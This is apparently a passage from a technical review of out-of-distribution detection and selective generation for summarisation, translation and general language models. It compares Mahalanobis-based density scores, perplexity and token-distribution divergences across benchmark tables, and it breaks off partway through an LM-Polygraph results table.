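where $c$ is the same for every text. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in $h$ would cancel. That would leave a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions plus a constant, which is exactly the form of a logistic regression. RMD estimates a separate covariance for each Gaussian, so the boundary it draws between familiar and foreign text can curve.

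The classifier does better than RMD on CNN/DailyMail inputs, at 0.997 against 0.828. The web text in C4 may well include pages like CNN's, which would help the classifier on this test. The classifier is less useful for judging how far a text has shifted. The RMD values of the two news datasets fell between those of XSum and those of the stories and chats, whereas the classifier's values for near and far datasets largely overlapped. A system meant to accept CNN articles but refuse chat logs would need scores that separate the two.

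Ren and colleagues also measured how each sentence affected a text's score by deleting the sentences one at a time and recomputing the score. In one Newsroom article, the sentences that raised the score were tweets with emojis that had ended up in the scraped page, while the main text lowered it.

### Why perplexity fails

Perplexity measures how predictable an output is given the input, not how familiar the input is. The token probabilities must sum to one for any input, so the model cannot lower all of them when the input is unfamiliar. It can therefore still make a confident prediction from an input unlike its training data.

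This could happen with the copyright notice because it is a fixed phrase. Once the model has written "All images", the remaining words are easy to predict, so the summary can have a low perplexity even though it has nothing to do with the article. But a good one-sentence summary of a BBC article could take many forms, and the model has to spread its probability among them. In the experiments, summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles did have lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles.

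The energy score partly tests this explanation. It uses the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, so it keeps their overall size, which is lost when the probabilities are made to sum to one. On SAMSum, this raises the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.981. On CNN/DailyMail, the AUROC rises only from 0.424 to 0.460, and on Newsroom, energy does worse than perplexity. The lost information seems to matter for far shifts but explains little of the failure on near ones.

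### Translation, and the exception of legal text

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller Transformer, with 512-dimensional embeddings, on the English–French data of WMT15, a 2015 translation competition. They fitted the in-domain Gaussian to WMT15 and the background Gaussian to ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. They used held-out WMT15 sentences as the negative cases and took the positive cases from three other WMT news sets, five specialised collections, and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments.

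The table orders the test sets by their overlap with the training data. Here the overlap is the share of a test set's distinct word sequences that also occur in the training data, again averaged as a geometric mean over sequence lengths of one to four words. The held-out WMT15 sentences have an overlap of 8.3%.

| Test set | Overlap (%) | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
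| Law | 7.7 | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| News discussions, development set | 5.1 | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| News 2014 | 4.9 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News discussions, test set | 4.6 | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Medical | 4.3 | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| IT | 4.0 | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Koran | 2.8 | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
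| MTNT | 2.5 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

Perplexity does not reliably detect inputs unlike the training data. Its AUROC is 0.343 for IT text and 0.657 for the Koran, so reversing its sign would improve the first result but worsen the second. COMET and Prism, used here to estimate translation quality without a reference translation, do little better. COMET ranges from 0.435 to 0.724 and Prism from 0.445 to 0.716. This is unsurprising, since both are meant to measure translation quality rather than detect unfamiliar inputs.

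The background Gaussian matters more for translation than for summaries. Input MD barely detects the 2014 news set, with an AUROC of 0.534. Subtracting the background distance raises this to 0.798, and raises the AUROC on MTNT from 0.668 to 0.943. The choice of background text made less difference. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4, the AUROC of input RMD changed by at most 0.05 on every test set except the legal one.

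Input embeddings also worked slightly better than output embeddings for translation, the opposite of the pattern for summaries. Output RMD scored 0.786 on the 2014 news set and 0.922 on MTNT, both slightly below input RMD.

Legal text is the exception. Input RMD had an AUROC of 0.389, meaning that a random legal sentence scored as more familiar than a random held-out training-domain sentence about 61% of the time. With C4 as the background, the AUROC fell to 0.269. None of the other scores detected the legal set either. Ren and colleagues suggest that shared vocabulary may contribute, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal sentences also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences.

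The rest of the table fits their explanation. The four sets with overlaps between 4.3% and 5.1% have input RMD values between 0.80 and 0.87, and the four with lower overlaps are all above 0.94. Input RMD may be responding largely to familiar vocabulary, though nine test sets are too few to settle the matter. It is also debatable whether the legal result is a mistake. The legal set counted as OOD because it came from another collection, but its wording is close to the training data and the model translates it well, so a user would not want a detector to flag it.

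### The same approach on T5 and BART

The evidence so far comes from only one summarisation model and one translation model. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues applied density-based scores to two other pretrained encoder-decoder models, T5 and BART, on translation, summarisation and question answering. They compared the scores mainly with deep ensembles, which use several separately trained models and were the leading method for such systems at the time. Density scores often detected shifted inputs better than the ensembles did, with a fraction of the computation. This agrees with the dropout result above and extends the evidence for density scores to question answering.

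### The single-Gaussian objection

Darrin and colleagues question MD's assumption that familiar texts cluster around the centre of a single Gaussian. If they don't, distance from that centre is not a sensible measure of unfamiliarity. For a classifier, one can fit a separate Gaussian to each class, but a text generator has no classes to divide its data by.

A distance based on a single mean and variance can mislead when the reference values form separate clusters. Suppose the values are −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 30.8. A new value of 5, in the middle of one cluster, has a distance of $5^2/30.8 \approx 0.81$. A new value of 0 has a distance of zero, so it appears typical even though no reference value is near it.

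Darrin and colleagues plotted the encoder states of translation models in two dimensions. Familiar and shifted texts each formed several clusters, which the fitted mean did not represent well. The plots show that the single-Gaussian assumption can be false, but not how often this harms detection. Ren and colleagues used a single Gaussian for their in-domain data and still reached AUROCs above 0.9 on most shifts. A Gaussian that fits poorly can still work well enough if shifted texts differ from familiar ones in a direction along which familiar texts hardly vary. It works poorly when shifted texts fall between the clusters of familiar texts. RMD does not remove this problem, because it subtracts one distance from another and measures each from a single centre.

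### Scores from token distributions

Darrin and colleagues propose an alternative, Rainproof, that needs no hidden states. It uses the full probability distribution over the vocabulary at each step of generation, whereas perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model picked. The simpler version measures how far each distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely, and averages the result over the output.

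They measure the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ in two ways. One is the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to improbable tokens. The other is the Fisher–Rao distance,

$$\text{FR}(p, q) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

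Darrin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ for the simpler version. At that setting both formulas depend on the same sum of square roots, so they rank individual distributions identically. They can still rank whole outputs differently after averaging.

Two distributions over a four-token vocabulary can give the top token the same probability but differ in their Rényi divergence from uniform. The divergence is 0.23 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.74 for 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, because it also reflects how the remaining 0.3 is spread. Darrin and colleagues found that detection improved when they gave less likely tokens more weight.

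Anyone reusing this score should check its sign. The paper describes it as the model's average uncertainty and treats inputs with high scores as out-of-distribution, but the formula gives more confident distributions higher scores because they are further from uniform.

The second version uses reference data, as MD does. It averages each output's token distributions into one, does the same for each output in a reference set, and scores a new output by the smallest divergence between its average and any average in the set. Because it compares the output with the nearest reference text rather than a common centre, familiar texts can form any number of clusters. Enlarging the reference set beyond about 1,200 texts made little difference.

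### The head-to-head figures

Darrin and colleagues tested these scores on three kinds of shift. For language shifts, they gave a translation model text in the wrong source language, such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish. For domain shifts, they gave it medical or parliamentary text in the right language. For dialogue shifts, they gave everyday chat, meetings and telephone calls to DialoGPT, a decoder-only model fine-tuned on task-oriented conversations. The table shows average AUROCs.

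| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average top-token probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Rényi, from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fisher–Rao, from uniform | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Rényi, nearest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fisher–Rao, nearest reference | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MD | 0.92 (0.81 from the separate results) | 0.78 | 0.84 |

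A Rényi score ranks first in every column, but the margin is uncertain. The paper's summary gives MD an AUROC of 0.92 on language shifts, but its detailed results for the six language pairs average 0.81. The 0.92 looks like an error, because the detailed results for the Rényi scores match the summary. If 0.81 is correct, MD also ranks below the nearest-reference scores.

The gap is widest for closely related languages. On Catalan sentences, the Rényi score from uniform reached 0.91 and MD reached 0.71. On Afrikaans given to a Dutch model, the figures were 0.87 and 0.74. Both did well on French news given to the Spanish model, at 1.00 and 0.93.

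AUROC doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches at a given threshold, so Darrin and colleagues also set each threshold to pass about 80% of familiar inputs. At that setting, the Rényi score from uniform caught 83.2% of language-shifted inputs and MD caught 60.1%. On domain-shifted inputs, MD caught 62.7%, the nearest-reference Rényi score 63.1%, and likelihood 24.2%. Detectors that need no reference data require no fitting. MD took 40 seconds to fit and then about 3 milliseconds per input, compared with 2 milliseconds for the Rényi score from uniform and about 90 for the nearest-reference version.

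These results weaken the case for plain MD more than the case for density scores in general. For the translation models, Darrin and colleagues computed MD from encoder states only, with no background Gaussian. In Ren and colleagues' translation tests, this was by far the weaker version of the method. A fair comparison would test the Rényi scores against RMD on the same data. It would also include a score that compares several sampled answers, which Darrin and colleagues left out.

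### Larger and more general models

Most scores did worse when the model had been trained on a wider range of text. Darrin and colleagues ran a smaller test on a large translation model that Facebook entered in the 2019 WMT competition. MD fell to 0.62 in that test, while the Rényi scores were 0.72 and 0.74 and likelihood was 0.47.

The researchers struggled to find a language that was unfamiliar to NLLB, a translation model built to cover as many languages as possible. Instead, they gave the model sentences in one language while telling it that they were in another. Likelihood was the best detector at 0.80, ahead of MD at 0.62 and the Rényi score from uniform at 0.57. The researchers argue that the sentences were not really OOD, because the model knew the language and only the label was wrong. A wrong label makes the output less probable without making the text unfamiliar, so likelihood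 detects it better than density does.

Ren and colleagues expected their method to carry over to decoder-only models. Apart from DialoGPT, Darrin and colleagues' closest test of this used BLOOMZ, a general-purpose multilingual model that follows instructions. They asked it to translate sentences into English and tried to detect the German ones, because its developers had not specifically trained it on German. Likelihood scored 0.54, the Rényi score from uniform 0.58, MD 0.66 and the nearest-reference Rényi score 0.71. The familiar sentences came from several languages and so probably formed several clusters, which should make the objection to a single Gaussian especially strong here. The nearest-reference score's lead of 0.05 over MD, on one language, is weak evidence for that objection. Reference data helped, but even the best detector rated a German sentence as less unusual than a familiar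 one in more than a quarter of pairs.

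## Withholding poor outputs when inputs have shifted

Selective generation needs a score that predicts output quality on both familiar and shifted inputs. Ren and colleagues tested density scores and perplexity for this purpose on their summarisation and translation models. When they pooled familiar and shifted articles, output RMD predicted summary quality better than perplexity did. For translations, perplexity was the better predictor. On both tasks, combining perplexity with a density score worked better than either alone.

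### Rating the outputs

Summaries from different datasets are hard to compare automatically because each dataset has its own style. XSum's reference summaries are usually one sentence long, while those in CNN/DailyMail have several sentences. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with its reference, can therefore give a good one-sentence summary of a CNN article a low score because it is short.

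For this reason, Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings. They took 100 articles or conversations from each of XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, and asked crowd workers to rate the model's summaries from 1 to 5 based on whether they were informative, faithful to the text and fluent. Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers divided the median rating by 5.

Human raters gave the summaries average scores of 0.698 for XSum, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit TIFU and 0.376 for SAMSum. The corresponding ROUGE-1 scores were 0.474, 0.226, 0.140 and 0.210. The CNN/DailyMail summaries had less than half the ROUGE-1 score of the XSum ones, although raters found them only slightly worse. Raters also scored the Reddit summaries higher than the SAMSum ones, but the Reddit summaries had the lower ROUGE-1 score.

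For translation, they used BLEURT, a neural metric that scores a translation between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a human reference. They scored 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the ten test sets, including the held-out WMT15 sentences.

### Correlation with quality

The table gives Kendall's correlation between each score and output quality, with signs flipped so that higher is better. "In-domain" covers only XSum or the held-out WMT15 sentences, and "all" pools every rated dataset.

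| Score | Summaries, in-domain | Summaries, all | Translations, in-domain | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Separate quality model | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

The separate model for summaries is an entailment model that estimates whether the article supports the summary. For translations it is COMET.

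On in-domain inputs, perplexity predicts quality much better than RMD, which is almost unrelated to the ratings of XSum summaries. But when the summaries from all four datasets are pooled, output RMD has a correlation of 0.385 with the ratings, well above perplexity's and about equal to that of the entailment model, which requires extra computation.

Pooling also helps RMD on translations, but not enough. Input RMD rises from 0.147 to 0.195, still well below perplexity's 0.286.

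### Why pooling changes the result for summaries

The correlations within each dataset explain how RMD can go from nearly useless to better than perplexity.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
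| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Input classifier | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Output classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |

Input RMD is near zero on three of the four datasets, but its pooled correlation is 0.336. The reason is that most of the pairs in the pooled set come from two different datasets. The 400 summaries make 79,800 pairs, of which 60,000, or 75%, cross datasets. Ignoring ties, and with datasets of equal size,

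$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\bar{\tau}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\tau_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs within a dataset, $\bar{\tau}_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the four within-dataset correlations, and $\tau_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation over pairs that cross datasets.

Here $w$ is about 0.25. Input RMD has an average within-dataset correlation of 0.033, so pairs within datasets contribute only about 0.01 of its pooled correlation of 0.336. The rest comes from pairs that span two datasets. Datasets that differ more from the training data also have lower average ratings, so a score that does little more than separate the datasets will still order most of those pairs correctly.

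This is useful if the system will receive such a mixture. Withholding every Reddit and SAMSum summary would raise the average rating from 0.537 to 0.661, without judging any summary individually. But if 94% of the articles came from the BBC and 2% from each of the other sources, only about 12% of pairs would come from two different datasets, and input RMD would be of little use for ranking the rest.

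Output RMD also correlates with quality within the shifted datasets, at 0.177, 0.214 and 0.314. This fits the researchers' suggestion that bad summaries look unlike human-written ones. A copyright notice, for example, would be an unusual summary of any article. Perplexity shows the opposite trend, with its correlation falling from 0.256 on XSum to 0.068 on SAMSum, so output RMD is most informative where perplexity is weakest.

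The classifier's results show that a score that detects shifted inputs well doesn't necessarily identify poor outputs well. It was the best detector of CNN/DailyMail articles, but it has the weakest pooled correlations in the table. Its values for near and far datasets overlap, so it does little to separate the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which people rated fairly highly, from the much worse summaries of chats.

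### How much 100 ratings can show

Small correlations can arise by chance when there are only 100 ratings per dataset. If a score has no relation to quality, the variance of Kendall's correlation over $n$ items is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)},$$

as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* explains. For 100 items, the standard deviation is 0.068, and about 95% of values would fall between −0.13 and 0.13. The formula assumes no ties, whereas ratings on a five-point scale have many, so the limit is approximate.

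By this test, output RMD's correlations within the three shifted datasets are unlikely to be due to chance. Input RMD's correlation on SAMSum, 0.133, is right at the limit. Perplexity's correlations on Reddit TIFU and SAMSum are too small to distinguish from zero.

The fall of 0.188 in perplexity's correlation with quality from XSum to SAMSum could be due to chance. By the same rough calculation, the correlations in two samples of 100 would differ by 0.19 or more about one time in twenty if perplexity had no relation to quality in either. However, Ren and colleagues also found that perplexity's correlation with quality fell as RMD rose when they grouped outputs by their RMD and measured quality by ROUGE-1 and BLEURT.

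The pooled comparison has 400 items, so a correlation must be above about 0.07 to be distinguishable from zero. All the pooled correlations are well above that, but the gap of 0.004 between output RMD and the entailment model is far too small to rank them.

### Translation and the legal sentences

The table orders the translation test sets by average BLEURT and gives the correlations within each set. With 1,000 sentences per set, correlations above about 0.04 in magnitude are unlikely to be due to chance. The last column uses the sum of the percentile ranks of perplexity and input RMD, explained below.

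| Test set | Average BLEURT | Perplexity | Input RMD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| News 2014 | 0.731 | 0.337 | 0.091 | 0.361 |
| Held-out WMT15 | 0.674 | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.671 | 0.375 | 0.115 | 0.410 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.664 | 0.352 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| Medical | 0.643 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
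| IT | 0.588 | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 |
| MTNT | 0.565 | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 |
| All | 0.636 | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

Perplexity has a positive correlation of at least 0.22 in every set. The correlation for input RMD never exceeds 0.20, and on the IT and Koran sentences, input RMD is slightly higher for the better translations.

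The legal set has the highest BLEURT, at 0.781, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences from the training domain. Its BLEU score, which measures word and phrase overlap with the reference, is also the highest, at 53.8 against 41.8. Input RMD tended to rate the legal sentences as more familiar than the held-out ones. The detection test counted this as an error, but it is the right result for selective generation. A detector that perfectly separated sentences by source would have withheld the legal sentences before any of the held-out ones.

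The 2014 news set is a case where RMD misleads. It scores as more foreign than the held-out sentences in 80% of pairs, yet its average BLEURT is higher, at 0.731. (BLEU puts it slightly lower, at 39.8.)

Input RMD orders the translation sets well overall. When the ten sets are ranked by how often RMD rates their sentences as more foreign than the held-out ones, the order agrees with average BLEURT for 39 of the 45 pairs of sets. But the pooled correlation is only 0.195, because quality varies a great deal within each set. A set's average is therefore a poor guide to the quality of any one translation. RMD's weak correlations within sets explain little of the low pooled figure, since about 90% of the pooled pairs compare sentences from different sets.

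### Combining density with perplexity

Perplexity and RMD make different mistakes on the translation sets. Perplexity is misleading for IT and subtitles because the model is usually more confident on these sentences than on the held-out ones, although it translates them worse. RMD flags both sets as out-of-domain in over 95% of pairs. Within a set, however, perplexity is more useful than RMD.

Ren and colleagues describe this as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a sentence has several good translations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. In their account, perplexity estimates aleatoric uncertainty and density estimates epistemic uncertainty, so a full estimate of uncertainty needs both.

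They combined the scores in two ways. The simpler one replaces each score with its percentile rank and adds the ranks. For a score $x$ with rank $R(x)$ among $N$ outputs,

$$\text{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N}\times 100, \qquad \text{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \text{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \text{PR}_{\text{RMD}}.$$

Percentile ranks put perplexity and RMD on the same scale, so they can be added. Suppose a copyright notice is at the 10th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for RMD, for a sum of 105. An ordinary, good summary of a BBC article is at the 60th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for RMD, for a sum of 80. The system would withhold the copyright notice first. If it used perplexity alone, it would withhold the summary first.

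The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. The researchers trained it on a random 10% of the data, with ROUGE-1 as the target for summaries and BLEURT for translations. Unlike adding ranks, it needs reference outputs for training, but it can weight the scores unequally.

On the pooled summaries, the correlation is 0.415 for perplexity plus output RMD and 0.422 for the regression, compared with 0.385 for output RMD alone. On the pooled translations, it is 0.361 for perplexity plus input RMD and 0.352 for the regression, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone and 0.336 for COMET. Learning the weights made little difference on either task.

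Including density does little harm on familiar inputs. On XSum, the correlation is 0.250 for the summed ranks and 0.256 for perplexity alone. On the held-out translations, the summed ranks do slightly better than perplexity alone, at 0.321 versus 0.309. On CNN/DailyMail, they reach 0.350, compared with 0.186 for perplexity alone and 0.177 for output RMD alone.

The combined score does worse than perplexity alone where RMD correlates with output quality in the wrong direction. Adding RMD lowers perplexity's correlation with quality from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT text. Giving density more weight can also hurt. Adding the ranks of both input and output RMD to that of perplexity lowers the pooled translation result from 0.361 to 0.311.

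A percentile rank also depends on the other outputs in the collection, so a system that scores one request at a time would need a stored collection to rank each output against. If that collection no longer resembled the incoming requests, the balance between perplexity and RMD could change.

### What happens as the system abstains

The quality-versus-abstention curves show how useful these correlations are for deciding which outputs to withhold. For summaries, output RMD gave higher average quality than perplexity or the entailment model at almost every abstention rate, and the combined scores gave higher quality still. The table gives the areas under the curves.

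| Score | Summaries, human rating | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Separate quality model | 0.469 | 0.207 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity + input RMD | 0.468 | 0.222 | 0.647 |
| Perplexity + output RMD | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

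These areas are useful for comparing scores but not as measures of average quality. Random rejection over the whole range would give an area equal to the overall average, which is 0.537 for the human ratings. Every score's area in the table is below that, even though the scores clearly correlate positively with the ratings, so the areas probably cover only part of the range.

Output RMD no longer outperforms perplexity on summaries when quality is measured with ROUGE-1, where both have an area of 0.221. The combined scores still outperform both. The case for combining density with perplexity therefore depends less on the quality metric than the case for replacing perplexity with density.

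Ren and colleagues also counted how many outputs from each dataset remained as the system withheld more of them by summed ranks. Broadly, the system withheld the datasets in order of average quality, lowest first. In summarization, the Reddit and SAMSum outputs went first. The system withheld hardly any CNN/DailyMail or XSum summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total, and XSum summaries lasted longest. In translation, the Koran, MTNT and subtitle sentences went first, while legal and held-out sentences lasted longest.

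One of the CNN/DailyMail articles with the worst combined scores was about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police. The model's summary was the copyright notice, and its median human rating was the lowest possible.

For translation, withholding outputs by perplexity gives better average quality up to an abstention rate of about 65%, and withholding by input RMD gives better quality beyond that. The researchers interpret this to mean that RMD is better at removing far-shifted examples and perplexity is better at removing near-shifted ones. But this is hard to reconcile with the fact that RMD removes the most shifted sentences first, at the low abstention rates where perplexity gives better quality.

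The dataset averages suggest another explanation. At high abstention rates, a system that uses perplexity keeps only the translations the model is most confident in. Many of these are likely to be IT text and subtitles, where its confidence is misleading. A system that uses RMD would mostly keep legal, held-out and 2014 news sentences, which have the three highest averages.

A PRR that stops at 50% rejection, as in the main LM-Polygraph tables, would never reach the region where RMD is better.

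### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

Adding ranks treats every output the same way. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) propose HUQ, a method that changes the formula according to how familiar the text is. They designed it for classifiers, which assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes.

HUQ takes an epistemic score $U_E$, such as MD, and an aleatoric score $U_A$, such as one minus the probability of the most likely class. It also needs a collection of texts $D$ to rank against, two thresholds and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Texts with $U_E \le \delta_{\min}$ count as familiar, and $D_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of familiar texts in $D$. With $R(u, D)$ as the rank of a score $u$ within $D$,

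$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_A(x), D_{\text{ID}}) & \text{if } U_E(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_A(x) \le \delta_{\max},\\ R(U_A(x), D) & \text{if } U_E(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_A(x) > \delta_{\max},\\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E(x), D) + \alpha\,R(U_A(x), D) & \text{if } U_E(x) > \delta_{\min}. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $D$ has 100 texts, of which 20 are familiar. HUQ handles three new texts as follows:

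1. A familiar text with a clear class is ranked only against the 20 familiar texts. If its aleatoric score ranks 12th, its HUQ score is 12. Such texts can never score much above 20, so they stay among the most trusted.
2. A familiar text close to the boundary between two classes is ranked against all 100 texts. If its aleatoric score ranks 97th, its HUQ score is 97.
3. For a less familiar text, HUQ mixes both ranks. If it ranks 90th by MD and 30th by the aleatoric score, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its HUQ score is 60.

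The mixture keeps some weight on the aleatoric score because a model can still make meaningful predictions about unfamiliar texts. If $\delta_{\min}$ is so low that no text counts as familiar, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, HUQ puts texts in the same order as summed percentile ranks. Unlike summed ranks, HUQ needs labelled data, because Vazhentsev and colleagues search for the $\alpha$ and thresholds that work best on a fifth of the training set.

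The HUQ experiments used eight datasets, five of them for detecting toxic language, and two classifiers, ELECTRA and BERT. The measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve, which adds up the errors among the predictions kept at each level of abstention, so lower is better. The table gives the ELECTRA results, averaged over five training runs. Values are comparable only within a row.

The "shift" column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained a logistic regression to tell training texts from test texts by their hidden states. They measured its success by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. A high value means the model's hidden states differ clearly between the two sets.

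| Dataset | Shift (F1) | Class probability | MD | HUQ with MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.75 | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| Twitter | 0.35 | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| 20 News Groups | 0.08 | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| SST-5 | 0.00 | 446 | 459 | 434 |

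HUQ is better than both of its components on six of the eight datasets, and the count is the same with BERT. The clearest gain is on 20 News Groups, where class probability and MD are about equal and HUQ lowers the area by 12%. On Amazon reviews, MD does much worse than class probability, and HUQ closes nearly all of that gap. Some of the other gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. HUQ adds less than 5% to prediction time, while the deep ensemble in the same study adds 400%.

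The gains tended to be smaller on datasets with a larger shift. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that errors on those datasets come mainly from unfamiliar texts, which density scores already handle well. Their results do not support this explanation very well, since MD does badly on Amazon reviews, which have the largest shift, but cuts the area by more than half on ParaDetox, which has almost none.

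This pattern differs from summarisation and translation, where density helped mainly by separating shifted datasets from familiar ones. Part of the reason may be that MD in a classifier measures the distance to the nearest class's Gaussian, so a familiar text that lies between two classes can also receive a high score. The single Gaussian used for a text generator gives no comparable information about which familiar inputs the model will get wrong.

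## Ranking the answers of general-purpose language models

Ren and colleagues tested models trained for a single task, either summarising BBC articles or translating English into French. A general-purpose language model performs many tasks from prompts, and its users often want to know which of its answers to similar questions to distrust. The benchmark in LM-Polygraph, an open-source Python library, tests uncertainty scores on this problem by using them to rank the outputs within each dataset separately. On most datasets, the density scores do little better than random.

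### The first release

The first results, in *LM-Polygraph*, cover the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and of Vicuna, a model made by fine-tuning Llama 2 for conversation. The six datasets cover summarizing news (XSum), writing email subject lines (AESLC), answering questions about a passage (CoQA) or a short artificial story (bAbI), and translating into English from German and from French.

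The release tested MD, RMD, RDE and two versions of HUQ, which combines a density score with a likelihood score. It fitted the density scores on 1,000 random training examples from each dataset. The published settings for CoQA add 1,000 documents from C4 for RMD's background Gaussian.

The table gives the average PRR over the six datasets. The quality metric is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares, in order, with its reference.

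| Score | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| MD | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| RMD | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| RDE | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| HUQ with MD | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| HUQ with RMD | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Most of MD's small positive average comes from bAbI, where its PRR is 0.36 for Vicuna and 0.31 for Llama 2. Without bAbI, the averages are 0.01 and −0.05. The bAbI result is weak evidence for MD because the test set has only 200 questions and MD's PRR for Llama 2 falls from 0.31 to −0.30 under a different quality metric. RMD does badly on the same questions, with a PRR of −0.25 for both models.

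Semantic entropy gains nothing over MSP here. Both HUQ versions do much better than the density scores they contain, but worse than MSP.

### The larger benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues posted a larger benchmark in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025. The benchmark uses the base versions of Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, which were not trained to follow instructions. Seven of its datasets test whether a score can identify poor outputs.

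| Dataset | Task | Examples in the prompt | Quality metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | Earlier questions in the conversation | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | Five | AlignScore |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Five | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Five | Accuracy |
| XSum | Short news summaries | None | ROUGE-L and AlignScore |
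| WMT14 | French to English | None | COMET and AlignScore |
| WMT19 | German to English | None | COMET and AlignScore |

The benchmark uses at most 2,000 test examples per dataset, except for MMLU, where it uses 100 questions per subject. As in the first release, it sets aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset to fit the scores that need fitting. The density scores therefore compare each answer with training examples from the same dataset as the question.

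For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues use AlignScore to check whether the model's output supports the reference answer. A correct answer with an added explanation can therefore receive a high rating, whereas an exact-match test would mark it wrong.

### Question answering

The table gives the PRR up to 50% rejection on the four question-answering datasets. Each cell lists the Stable LM value first, then the Mistral value.

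| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
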